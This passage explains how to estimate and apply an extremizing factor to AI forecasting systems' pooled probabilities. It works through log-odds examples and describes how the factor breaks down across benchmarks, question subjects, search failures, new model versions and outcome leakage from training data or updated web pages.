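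Alur and colleagues took a weighted average of their system's forecasts and prediction-market prices. On the 1,610 harder questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), while an average with about one third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, so the system must have contributed something that the price lacked. On an easier set of 76 questions, the average scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075, but there the system had seen the market price before making its forecasts. Without the price, it scored 0.085. Since the weights had to add up to 1, neither result shows whether a more extreme forecast would have been better.

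### Estimating d from resolved questions

A developer with a record of forecasts and outcomes can estimate d instead of borrowing it. The record must include the prior, every source's forecast and the outcome for each resolved question. The developer then applies the extremizing formula to all the questions and picks the single value of d that gives the best logarithmic or Brier score. Standard software can do this as a logistic regression on the average update, with the prior log-odds as a fixed term and no intercept.

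Suppose the pooled forecast was 70% on each of 100 questions with a prior of 50%, and 80 of the events happened. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39 and those of 70% are 0.85, so the estimate of d is 1.39/0.85, or 1.64. With a prior of 30%, the same forecasts and outcomes would give 1.32. The estimate is also imprecise, because chance alone could easily move the number of events between 72 and 88, which corresponds to values of d from about 1.1 to 2.3 with the 50% prior. Questions about the same election or company have related outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

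The estimate is specific to one system and one kind of question. Alur and colleagues also fitted the rescaling on a different benchmark and then applied it to ForecastBench. The score was 0.1104, better than the 0.1140 without rescaling but worse than the 0.1071 they got by fitting on other ForecastBench questions. About half of the benefit was therefore lost when the rescaling was fitted on a different benchmark.

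Whether to extremize or hedge can even depend on the subject of the questions. In Peng and colleagues' study, a pair's d, measured from 50%, is the sum of its two log-odds weights. Among the best pairs, d ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 on political questions and was above 1 in 10 of the 12 groups. On financial questions, it ranged from 0.29 to 1.20 and was below 1 in seven of nine groups. If a pair's weighted average log-odds corresponded to 75%, the highest political d would raise the answer to 79%, and the lowest financial d would reduce it to 58%. The groups also contained different models, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

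Changes in retrieval can also make an extremizing factor unsuitable. On 64 live market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Without search, replacing every forecast with 50% would have improved the score. If the search tool failed and the system kept answering, a factor above 1 that suited the system with search could make its forecasts much worse. Less obvious changes have milder effects. If a developer adds a shared cache, for example, runs that used to find different documents may start reading the same ones, and the old factor will be too large.

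A new model may be calibrated differently from its predecessor. The factor of 1.73 turns a 90% forecast into 98%, which may be about right for a model whose forecasts are too close to 50%. But if the next model is well calibrated, the events it puts at 90% will fail to happen one time in ten, while the rescaled forecasts imply only about one time in 46.

The developer could rerun the old questions with the new model to get a fresh estimate quickly, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. In Douven's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the correct side of 50% for 70% of the questions resolved before its training data ended and for 44% of those resolved later. A d fitted to the earlier questions would be too large, because forecasts based on remembered outcomes deserve more confidence than real forecasts.

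Search results can also reveal outcomes, even when the search tool has a date limit, because websites update old pages. Alur and colleagues estimated that this affected 1.65% of their search results, and removing the suspicious forecasts hardly changed their score. But when they ran their system with gpt-oss-120b, 17% of its queries returned information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. To avoid both problems, a developer has to record the new model's forecasts on questions that are still open and wait for the answers.
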